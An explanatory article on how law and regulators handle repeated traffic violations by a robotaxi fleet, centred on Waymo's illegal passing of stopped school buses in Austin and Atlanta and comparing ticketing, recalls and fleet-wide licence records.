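# Legal accountability when one software policy repeats the same violation across a fleet

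## The school bus violations and the basic law

Traffic law developed around individual human drivers. A police officer tickets a driver, a court decides whether that driver is guilty, and a state agency records the conviction against that driver. Automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, fit this arrangement badly because one company may run thousands of cars on the same software. A single flaw or design choice can produce the same offence in many cars and several cities within weeks. Legislators, courts and regulators must then decide who answers for those offences, how to count them, and whether they belong under traffic enforcement, vehicle safety regulation, criminal law or civil claims for damages.

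In engineering, a policy is the software that turns what a car senses into what it does. An instance is one copy of the policy running in one car. A fleet is all the cars that run the same policy under one company, and the operator is the company that deploys the fleet and is legally responsible for it. A ticket may change how one human drives, but an operator that changes a policy changes how every car running it drives, often within days.

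During 2025 and early 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, repeatedly broke the law in Atlanta and Austin, Texas, by driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. All 50 states and the District of Columbia require traffic in both directions to stop for a loading school bus on a two-lane road with no median (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026), though states differ about wider roads.

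### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side of the bus. Video of the manoeuvre reached the news. On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation.

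NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the only incident the agency had on file. Its investigators thought there had probably been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The inference from one incident to others is much stronger for a fleet than for human drivers, because one car's bad manoeuvre is decent evidence about every car with the same policy.

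The investigators guessed right. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymos. After the Atlanta story, district police reviewed the recordings and found Waymos passing buses in Austin too, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

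Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that they had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

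Waymo was installing the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some or all of the cars in the five later passes may still have been running the old software. The passes are therefore better evidence for the district's complaint that the repair was slow than for its complaint that the repair did not work. Evidence on whether the repair worked came later.

On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or would stop service at school hours, and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 3 December the agency formally demanded records and warned of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if Waymo did not answer (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Two days later Waymo announced a voluntary recall. It maintained that its November update was already sufficient and said it would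 not suspend service around schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

Waymo explained the cause in the form it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The policy includes features that keep a car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the policy predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction to the bus. It then gave priority to clearing the way over staying stopped, and drove on with the bus's stop arm still out.

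The same form shows when the company learned of the problem and how it responded. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event of this kind on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. On 2 December a more senior board, which had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, decided on a recall. The fix was two weeks old by then, and no cars still needed it. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify.

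Waymo tied 12 citations to this behaviour, for events between 25 September and 14 November. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, in The Truth About Cars, quotes a CBS News interview in which a district spokesperson put the number in Austin alone at 20 by 1 December. At least eight Austin citations were therefore not among those Waymo had tied to the defect it described, either because they had other causes or because Waymo had not yet traced them. The difference is easy to miss because all the passes look alike from the pavement.

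### After the update

In early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park so the company could test two of its cars for four hours. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. Blad reported that a Waymo drove through the opposing lane on 19 December as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

Federal investigators have published the most detail about a pass on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone or order a repair. An empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin met a school bus coming the other way with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the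 first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car from a distance. A fourth vehicle went by before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it.

This pass broke the same Texas law as the autumn ones, but this time the car had stopped correctly and then proceeded because a person gave it a bad answer remotely. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles might not have prevented it. The design is still open to question, because someone at Waymo chose to let a remote answer release a car from a stop it had already made.

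Another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, and the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. It has not determined the cause. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the board's position in its headline, because the board had released only preliminary facts. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation was still running in November 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

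On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is a federal investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and why the later incidents occurred.

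NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents it counted came after the software update, but that period was several times longer than the two months or so in which the recalled behaviour could produce incidents before the update, even excluding the summer holidays. To tell whether passes became rarer, one would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. In January Waymo's chief safety officer loosely estimated "thousands" of encounters a week nationwide. NHTSA had asked for the exact number for each car in its December 2025 request. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has marked even its total of incidents confidential, so outsiders have neither number. The query does establish the narrower but still important fact that Waymo's cars went on committing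 the same offence after the company identified the flaw, changed the policy in every affected car and reported the repair to the government.

### How many violations there were

The published totals disagree, mostly because reporters took them on different dates.

| Date of the count | Austin | Atlanta | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | not given | Austin ISD |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | at least 6 | The Truth About Cars |
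| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | not given | School Transportation News |
| 29 January 2026 | 23 | 9, since May 2025 | Blad |
| 9 November 2026 | 19 | 6 | Claims Journal |

The last row gives the total of 25 that recent coverage tends to repeat, but its figures match counts from about a year earlier. No published explanation accounts for the drop from 24 to 23 in January. The figure of 23, which Blad links to the NTSB's decision to investigate, is probably an older tally. The public record holds at least 33 passes, counting the lower January figure, Atlanta's nine, and one more in Austin on 25 March 2026.

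The counts also measure slightly different things. Austin ISD counted passes that its cameras recorded. In its recall report, Waymo counted citations that it could link to one software behaviour. NHTSA's information request is broader and includes passing a bus whose stop arm has only begun to extend. Atlanta's tally starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. If any of those nine passes happened before that release, the recalled defect could not have caused it.

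Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had "received no citations since March". The public record is consistent with that, since the latest known illegal pass of a school bus was on 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added that pass to its investigation. However, the statement is the company's own, and some passes may not have led to citations, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and then an officer who acts on the evidence. The period also includes a summer in which few school buses ran. The lack of citations is a fairly good sign for the cars' recent behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the problem is over.

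### What happens to a human driver

Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning, and human drivers commit the vast majority of stop-arm violations in Austin. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code makes it a misdemeanour to pass a school bus in these circumstances.

An officer who sees a driver illegally pass a school bus writes a citation, which is a formal accusation. The driver can pay the fine or contest the citation in court. A driver who pays, or who contests it and loses, is normally convicted and fined. In Texas the fine is $500 to $1,250 for a first school bus offence and higher for a repeat within five years. Many states also put penalty points on the driver's record. Georgia adds six points for passing a school bus and suspends the licence of a driver who reaches 15 within 24 months, so a third conviction in that period leads to suspension. Texas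 has no points system now, but a judge can suspend a licence for up to six months after a second school bus conviction. Driving on a suspended licence is a further offence.

Penalties increase with repeat violations because repetition is evidence about the driver. A driver who passes a stopped school bus once may have had a lapse of attention, but by the third violation a court has reason to expect a fourth. Suspending the driver's license then protects children whether or not the driver has learned from the earlier penalties.

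Bus cameras usually lead to a shorter process. The ticket is a civil penalty rather than a criminal charge. It goes to the registered owner and adds no points, since a photograph of a number plate does not show who was driving. The $300 tickets that Waymo received in Austin appear to be of this kind, and twenty of them come to $6,000.

Only the first step of this system works for a fleet. Police in both cities cited the company, but a company has no driver's licence on which points could collect, and each of its cars has its own number plate. A judge who wanted to suspend "the driver" would first have to decide whether to suspend one car, every Waymo in Austin, or the policy wherever it runs. On 20 November, Austin ISD demanded what amounted to a part-time suspension of the local fleet, but the district could not compel Waymo to comply.

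### The legal concepts

Most traffic violations are strict-liability offences, so the prosecutor has to prove what the driver did but not intent, knowledge or carelessness. That suits software well enough, because no one has to establish what a Waymo intended when it drove past a stop arm.

More serious crimes also require a mental state. American criminal codes generally recognise four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness (consciously running a serious risk) and negligence. Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It also matters in civil law, where a person who injures someone through negligence has to pay for the harm. The remote agent's mistaken "No" could raise a question of negligence about the agent, and Waymo's decision to keep its cars running during school hours after the district had sent it a list of 19 passes could raise one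 about the company.

A product defect is a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes it unreasonably dangerous. In a recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect to the regulator and repairs it. For software, the repair can be an update that the owner never notices. A recall does not by itself settle who was at fault in a particular incident. The law firm Reyes Law tells potential clients that recall 25E-084 would be only one piece of evidence in a civil claim.

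Under vicarious liability, an employer or company is liable for acts that others do on its behalf. If a bus company's driver runs over a cyclist on the job, the cyclist can sue the bus company. The rule ordinarily depends on a person having done something wrong. It could naturally apply to the agent in Michigan if that agent was acting for Waymo. When a policy drives past a bus with no human involved in the decision, there is no such person, and a court has to extend the rule or look for fault in the company itself.

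### Twenty-five offences or one

The 25 passes in the Reuters count can be counted as the acts of 25 offenders, or at least as 25 separate offences by separate cars. Each pass put different children at a different bus in danger, and a camera could photograph each number plate. The passes can also be counted as 25 offences by one offender, because the same policy drove every car, and a human driver with that record would have lost their licence long ago.

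An engineer might see a single defect, which Waymo introduced in August and removed in November. Waymo described the matter to NHTSA in roughly those terms, and for about a dozen of the citations that may well be right. It accounts less well for the passes that Waymo never tied to the August release, or for the one that followed a remote agent's mistake. One could also see the violations as a company decision, since people at Waymo chose when to send out the fix, how to use remote agents, and whether to keep driving at school hours in the meantime.

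The choice among these readings has practical consequences. It determines whether the sanction is a few thousand dollars, a suspension, a software update or a prosecution. There are five main views of what the law should do:

1. Ticket every violation. Police would treat each pass as its own offence and send the operator the bill, much as they do with human drivers.
2. Treat the fleet as one driver with one record. Violations by any car would add up, and a regulator could restrict or suspend the operator's permit as a state suspends a licence.
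3. Treat the repeated violation as a defect to repair. The main aim would be to correct the policy in every car, through recalls and follow-up investigations such as RQ26006.
4. Hold the company criminally responsible, at least where its managers knew about the violations and let them continue.
5. Let civil claims set the price. People whom the cars injure would sue, and the cost would push the operator towards safer software. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus passes it attributed to the recalled defect or in the Austin events it addressed in January, so this approach would so far have cost it little.

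## First view: ticket every violation

The simplest response is to ticket the operator each time one of its cars breaks a traffic law and charge it what a human driver would pay. Much of the appeal is fairness. In 2025 Atlanta's police rules barred officers from writing citations for cars with no human operator, and the lawyer Chris Timmons complained to WSB-TV (2025) that there seemed to be "two sets of rules", one for people and one for robots. Waymo does not ask for an exemption, and a spokesperson said in Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* that the company pays valid tickets "like any other driver".

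Most traffic violations are strict-liability offences, so tickets can also be issued without establishing what the policy predicted or which manager knew about the flaw, either of which could take months. Existing systems can handle the volume. A school bus camera programme in Georgia issued more than 98,000 citations in the 2023–24 school year, according to School Transportation News' *Addy's Law in Georgia targets illegal passers of school buses*.

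Finally, tickets leave a public record. NHTSA marked its total of Waymo's school bus incidents confidential, but reporters got the company's parking tickets in San Francisco and Austin from city records, which listed the type of each violation and, in San Francisco, the address. Such records are very useful for a fleet, because someone who sees only one car can't detect a pattern across hundreds.

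### Why parking tickets came first

A parking ticket is a civil fine that attaches to the vehicle. An officer leaves it on the windscreen, and the registered owner pays no matter who parked the car. An Austin transport spokesperson told Axios that ticketing a driverless car for parking is, if anything, "more straightforward" than ticketing an ordinary one.

A moving violation, such as running a red light, is traditionally a charge against the person driving. California police had to present such a ticket to a human driver, so they could not give one to a robotaxi (The Washington Times, 2025). In September 2025, police in San Bruno caught a Waymo making an illegal U-turn and had no way to cite it (SFist's *Waymo in hot water after robotaxi illegally blows past schoolbus*, 2025). Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the operator a notice of noncompliance instead (Greenberg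 Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*).

Atlanta used two systems at once. From May 2025, a police officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had to write a report, because the courts could not process a citation. But the same department mailed Waymo six notices of violation for passing school buses, at $1,000 each, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo could therefore pay less when an officer saw one of its cars pass a school bus than when a camera recorded it.

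### Who the driver is

Several states have tried to close this gap by naming a driver, a recipient for the ticket, or both. In Texas, a 2017 law treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator for traffic purposes. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, from 2025, makes the driving system the operator. Any citation goes to the company authorized by the state to run the car commercially, or to the car's owner if there is no authorization. The new rule is easier to apply when different firms own the software and the cars, because police can look up the authorized company.

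Arizona also treats the driving system as the driver. Before running cars there without a human driver, a company must acknowledge in writing that it may receive the tickets (Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*). The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 2253* (2026) is more modest. When an officer decides that a driverless car has committed a traffic offence, the notice or citation goes to the registered owner by first-class post.

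Georgia's law is vaguer and does not specify who gets the ticket. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 219* (2017) defines an operator to include any person who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" with its driving system on. A company fits that definition, but a literal reading might also include a passenger who orders a ride. Drew Ashby, a lawyer who represents people injured in crashes, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Waymo is the driver and that prosecutors could charge it, but he doubted they would want to take on such a complicated case over a misdemeanour.

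The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model law that takes effect only in states that enact it, makes a company the driver of an automated vehicle. Its commentary describes automated vehicles as "driven not by individuals or even computers but by companies". A company volunteers for this role by filing a declaration with the state, and no one can register an automated vehicle unless such a company has accepted the role for that vehicle.

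The model act then requires the company to take reasonable steps to make its cars obey the rules of the road, and makes it responsible for any violation they still commit. A company that releases a policy capable of crossing a double yellow line has not necessarily broken the law by doing so, since crossing the line is sometimes the safe thing to do. But if one of its cars is caught speeding, the company gets the ticket. The act is probably the clearest statement of the first view, because it does not treat releasing imperfect software as an offence in itself but holds the operator responsible for each violation that results.

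A statute needs to specify who receives the ticket, because software cannot pay a fine. If it does, it matters little in practice whether the statute calls the software or the company the driver. Texas and Arizona reach nearly the same result as the model act in a slightly odd way, by treating one entity as the driver and holding another responsible for the driving.

### Writing a ticket in Austin

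Even with a named recipient, a ticket for a driverless car is harder to issue than one for a human driver. An Austin police officer can cite a human driver in a few minutes. For a driverless car, Axios reported, the officer has to complete a sworn affidavit describing the violation and submit it to the municipal court. The citation then goes to the registered owner, usually a corporation.

The court then has to work out who represents the company, summon that person, and deal with the company's lawyers. If the company ignores an order, the court has few ways to enforce it. A judge can issue an arrest warrant for a driver who fails to appear, but not for a corporation. Some parking offences, including stopping in a space for disabled people, also follow this slower route.

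Austin police had issued only six citations of this kind to driverless cars by about June 2026, although Waymo had been carrying passengers in the city for more than a year. The six presumably exclude tickets from the school district's bus cameras, since there were about 20 of those by December 2025. The cars may rarely break moving rules in front of police, but Lieutenant William White, who serves on the city's autonomous vehicle task force, told council members that the procedure was "more time-consuming and cumbersome" for officers. That gives an officer with other calls waiting a reason to let a minor violation go.

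This is a paperwork problem, and legislators could fix much of it. Tennessee's mailed citations remove the roadside difficulty. The model act would help with the summons by requiring each company to appoint a state agency to accept legal papers on its behalf. Until states make changes like these, ticketing will work best for parking violations, where the danger is usually lowest.

### Waymo's parking tickets

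San Francisco has the longest record. Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets there between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 a ticket, according to city transport agency data published in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). In all of 2024 it received 589, at about $110 each.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Waymo's Bay Area fleet |
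|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | more than 800 (August 2025) |
| 1 January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | about 146 | more than 1,200 (September 2026) |

Fleet growth explains much of this increase, but probably not all of it. In *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites* (2026), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer calculated that tickets rose from 5.2 per car in 2025 to an annual rate of 6.3 in 2026. These rates are rough because the fleet figures cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come only from San Francisco. The true 2026 rate may be higher, because the fleet count of 1,200 was taken after the period ended. The rise could also reflect more trips per car or closer attention from parking officers. Without the number of pick-ups and drop-offs, no one outside the company can tell whether a typical stop became more or less likely to break the law. The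 figures show no sign that $957,008 in fines reduced tickets per car.

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco cluster at certain locations. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) lists 577 at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. Those three places account for 15 per cent of the total. About a quarter of all the tickets were for stopping in stands, which the city reserves for buses and other specific vehicles.

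Electrek interprets the clusters as places where the policy keeps making the same decision. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, argues instead that San Francisco has so little free kerb that a taxi often cannot stop legally close enough to where its passengers want to be. These explanations can both be true. According to The Washington Times, a robotaxi typically pulls into a restricted zone when the alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. If so, many of these tickets come from how the policy weighs the parking rules against the passenger's convenience. Waymo could change that trade-off at 85 North Point Street tomorrow, though some customers would have to walk farther.

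Austin has issued far fewer tickets, but an even larger share of them are for one violation. City records that The Wall Street Journal obtained show 83 tickets worth $9,325, 64 of them for stopping in tow-away zones (Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*). Waymo had paid $7,433 of this by 15 July 2026. The published categories add up to more than 83, perhaps because some tickets list two violations. Axios, also using city data, counted only 20 Waymo parking tickets from November 2024 to the end of May 2026, and no one has publicly explained the difference.

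Popa (2026) writes in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* that "the fleet keeps repeating the error." The ticketing process has no step for asking why. Each ticket is a separate debt that ends when Waymo pays it, so the city can collect 64 fines for what may be one software setting without asking the company to change it.

### When a fine becomes a price

The main objection to this view is that an operator will treat a small, fixed fine as a running cost if paying it is cheaper than obeying the law. Ottenheimer calls such a fine "a permit with a per-diem" and puts San Francisco's at $1.96 per car per day, which is less than a garage near the wharf would charge. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Electrek that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo".

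Legislators set these fines with individual people in mind. A $115 ticket cuts into a driver's weekly budget, and the person who pays it usually chose where to stop. A fleet operator has no driving licence to lose. Its accounts department pays the fine, and the software policy stays the same unless an engineer has a reason to change it.

How much this matters depends on the offence. If a car blocks a loading bay for forty seconds and the delay costs other people less than the $115 fine, a city could reasonably accept the fine and do nothing more. But no city wants to sell permission to pass a stopped school bus at any price. Atlanta's six notices came to $6,000. A Georgia lawmaker argued in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless car illegally passes stopped school bus in Atlanta* that a $1,000 fine was not enough when the offender was a manufacturer.

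Ottenheimer adds that the city comes to depend on the income, which is roughly $860,000 a year. That worry seems overstated for a transport agency with a budget of more than $1 billion, though it could be more justified in a small town.

The obvious reply is to raise the fines, as California has done for one offence. From 2028, local authorities will be able to fine an operator up to $10,000 when its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That is almost 90 times the average San Francisco parking ticket. But 30 minutes is a long delay at a fire, and the fine does not cover the shorter obstructions that worry firefighters. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), a fire department spokesperson described engines meeting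 a Waymo nose to nose and the car responding to the siren by stopping in their way.

In July 2026, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan proposed a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response. A city that charges this kind of fee accepts that the fine is a price and tries to set it correctly. Such a fee works better for harms the city can measure in staff hours than for danger to a child.

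Another option is to make fines escalate, as Texas does for people who pass a second school bus within five years. The total depends heavily on the schedule. If the first ticket costs $300, as Waymo's school bus tickets in Austin did, and each later one costs $300 more than the last, twenty tickets come to $63,000. If the fine doubles each time instead, the twentieth ticket alone costs about $157 million. Escalation also penalises large fleets. A fleet of a thousand cars will reach its twentieth violation long before any individual driver does, even if its cars drive more carefully, so a fair schedule would have to allow for exposure, meaning the miles or encounters over which the violations occurred.

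Fines could also depend on revenue. Finland sets its larger speeding fines according to the driver's income, and European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be harder for a rich company to ignore. However, a legislature would have to choose between Waymo's revenue and Alphabet's, which is much larger. A start-up whose car passed the same bus would also pay very little for endangering the same children.

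Both replies weaken the argument from equal treatment, since the operator would no longer pay what a human driver pays. Defenders can answer that equal treatment means an equal burden, and that $300 does not burden Alphabet. That is a good answer for revenue-linked fines, but escalating fines raise a further problem because Waymo's tickets are spread across hundreds of number plates. Before a court could charge more for the twentieth violation, it would have to treat the violations of every car in the fleet as one offender's record.

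## Second view: treat the fleet as one driver with one record

A fleet's past violations help predict its future ones, much as a person's do, but one car's violations also help predict another's. If each car had its own record, hundreds of cars might show one violation or none, and a licensing authority would see no reason to act. Supporters of the single-driver approach would instead add up the violations of every car and record them against the operator. If the total got too high, the state would suspend or restrict the whole fleet.

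Austin ISD's lawyers reasoned similarly when they asked Waymo to take all its cars off the road during school hours, not only the ones bus cameras caught. The approach also addresses Philip Koopman's complaint that the price of a ticket is nothing to Waymo, because a month without passengers would cost the company far more than 20 school bus tickets.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld described a fleet as a single driver in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 article in the *California Law Review* about how courts should decide whether a self-driving car is reasonably safe. He was not arguing for suspensions. Since the same operating system drives every car, he argued, the whole fleet's experience is that of one driver, and enough test miles will show how well that driver performs. A manufacturer whose system did well in such tests, and that warned buyers about the remaining risk,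 would then avoid liability for most crashes while the system was working as designed. Insurers could use the same data to set premiums.

Geistfeld's version counts the miles in which nothing went wrong as well as the crashes. Anyone who uses the idea to justify a suspension should count both.

### Points for people, notices for operators

California has a points system for human drivers and, since July 2026, a much looser arrangement for robotaxi operators. Most moving violations add one point to a person's record, and the most serious, such as drunk driving, add two. Under section 12810.5 of the state's Vehicle Code, a driver with four points in 12 months, six in 24 or eight in 36 is presumed negligent, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend their licence. The rule on illegally passing school buses is stricter, and a third conviction within three years brings a one-year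 suspension. Because the thresholds are fixed, drivers can work out how close they are to losing their licence, and the DMV does not have to decide in each case how many violations are too many.

The arrangement for operators began with AB 1777, which Assembly member Phil Ting introduced in 2024 to let police ticket driverless cars. Legislators weakened the bill late in its passage, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The version the governor signed lets police report a violation to the DMV instead. The legislature's analysis noted that the bill did not establish what would happen to a company after a report.

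In California, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's operator, which the state's rules call the "manufacturer". California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.

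The operator then has 72 hours from receipt to forward the notice to the DMV. The limit drops to 24 hours if the officer has marked the notice for priority review because the car's driving looked dangerous. An operator that misses the deadline risks having its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Each notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and whether the driving system was on. The DMV can also ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. An investigator could use this material to find out whether ten notices have the same cause, which ten paid parking tickets would not reveal. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the department would review each incident, investigate where necessary and decide what the company had to fix.

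### Gaps in the notice system

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release for the new rules, said police could "cite AV companies for moving violations". But the notice a company receives carries no set fine and adds no points. In California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that June, committee staff contrasted this with a human driver's ticket, which brings a financial penalty and, after enough violations, a license suspension. Staff also found it unclear what the DMV would do about a notice, if anything.

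The staff also criticized how notices reach the DMV. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so it depends on the accused company to forward the notice, and the staff could not see how an officer would check that it had arrived. An operator would be foolish to hide a notice, because its whole business depends on its permit, but the DMV might never learn of one that went missing by accident.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the department changed a deadline to run from when a company receives a notice. Companies had objected to the deadline running from when the officer issued the notice, because a mailed one could take days to reach them. The DMV also accepted that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule, though the company must keep its contact details accurate. That is fair to operators, but it leaves lost notices unaccounted for. The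 legislature could fix this by having police send the DMV a copy of each notice when they issue it.

The DMV also deleted a paragraph about enforcement from the section on notices, reasoning that other sections already allow it to refuse, restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. The legal reasoning seems sound, since the department can treat a run of notices as evidence when it uses those powers. However, no rule obliges it to act after any particular number of notices. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that the department had singled out "repeated or severe" noncompliance, but an operator can't tell from that phrase how many violations count as repeated.

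A points total would be easier to defend if it counted convictions rather than notices. A human driver gets points only after a conviction, but a notice is an officer's allegation that no court hears. If notices added points automatically, an operator could lose its permit over unproven violations, so a points system would need a way for operators to contest each notice.

There appears to be no public count of the notices that California police have issued since 1 July 2026. The DMV should be able to produce one, because operators submit every notice electronically on a standard template. It should also be able to compare the count with the distance driven. Operators' monthly data reports began on 26 August, according to California DMV (2026), and the new rules require operators to report their total miles. Until the department publishes both figures, outsiders cannot tell whether California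 police are using the notices or, like police in Austin, rarely doing the paperwork.

### From suspension to restriction

The DMV's power over permits matters more than the notices do. Under the state's 2018 rules, the department could respond to a failing fleet only by suspending or revoking its permit. The Assembly staff counted just two companies that the department had acted against.

The first was Pony.ai, one of whose test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors had shut down the driving system less than three seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the repair for all three cars in the recall. The DMV had reasonably treated one car's crash as evidence about every car with the same software, but it did not let the fleet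 back on the road until late 2022, long after the error was corrected, and then only with safety drivers.

The second company was Cruise, the robotaxi business of General Motors. In August 2023, days after another state regulator allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down and had no power to order anything milder, so it negotiated. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The arrangement ended less than three months later, when the DMV took away Cruise's permits after a serious crash on 2 October.

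The April 2026 rules turned that kind of bargain into a legal power. The DMV can now order an operator to:

- run fewer cars, in one area or everywhere
- stay out of certain places, road types or weather
- operate for fewer hours
- put a test driver or support worker in the car under certain conditions.

An operator can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can still suspend or revoke a permit, for instance if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The law firm Covington pointed out that the rules do not define that phrase, which gives the DMV wide discretion. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, the largest operator, from the state's freeways, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

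These tools suit different problems. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of fire engines it blocks, but each remaining car is as likely to block one as before. Cutting the fleet made sense for Cruise in 2023, when much of the trouble came from the number of stalled cars on busy streets. It would work poorly for a flaw like Waymo's, because the remaining cars might still drive past a stopped school bus. Limiting hours or places works better for that flaw because it keeps the policy out of the situation it handles badly.

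### Objections to a single record

Waymo's fleet drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year, while the average American driver covers roughly 13,500. If each violation added one point, the fleet would reach California's four-point threshold in a year with one recorded violation every 5.6 million miles, compared with about one every 3,400 miles for the average driver. Applying the human points system unchanged would therefore suspend almost any large fleet, however well it drove.

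California law already offers a partial answer, because the DMV has to consider how much a human driver drives when that person contests the presumption of negligence at a hearing. For fleets, a regulator could go further and set the threshold as a rate per million miles. It could also give extra weight to violations with a common cause. Ten mistakes over 20 million miles may be bad luck if they are unrelated, but a shared cause gives good reason to expect more.

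Software updates create a problem that human licensing doesn't have. A person with three points in March is still the same driver in April, but a fleet may drive quite differently after an update. If every release began with a clean record, an operator could erase its history by changing the code, but if old violations counted in full for three years, the operator would get no credit for fixing the fault.

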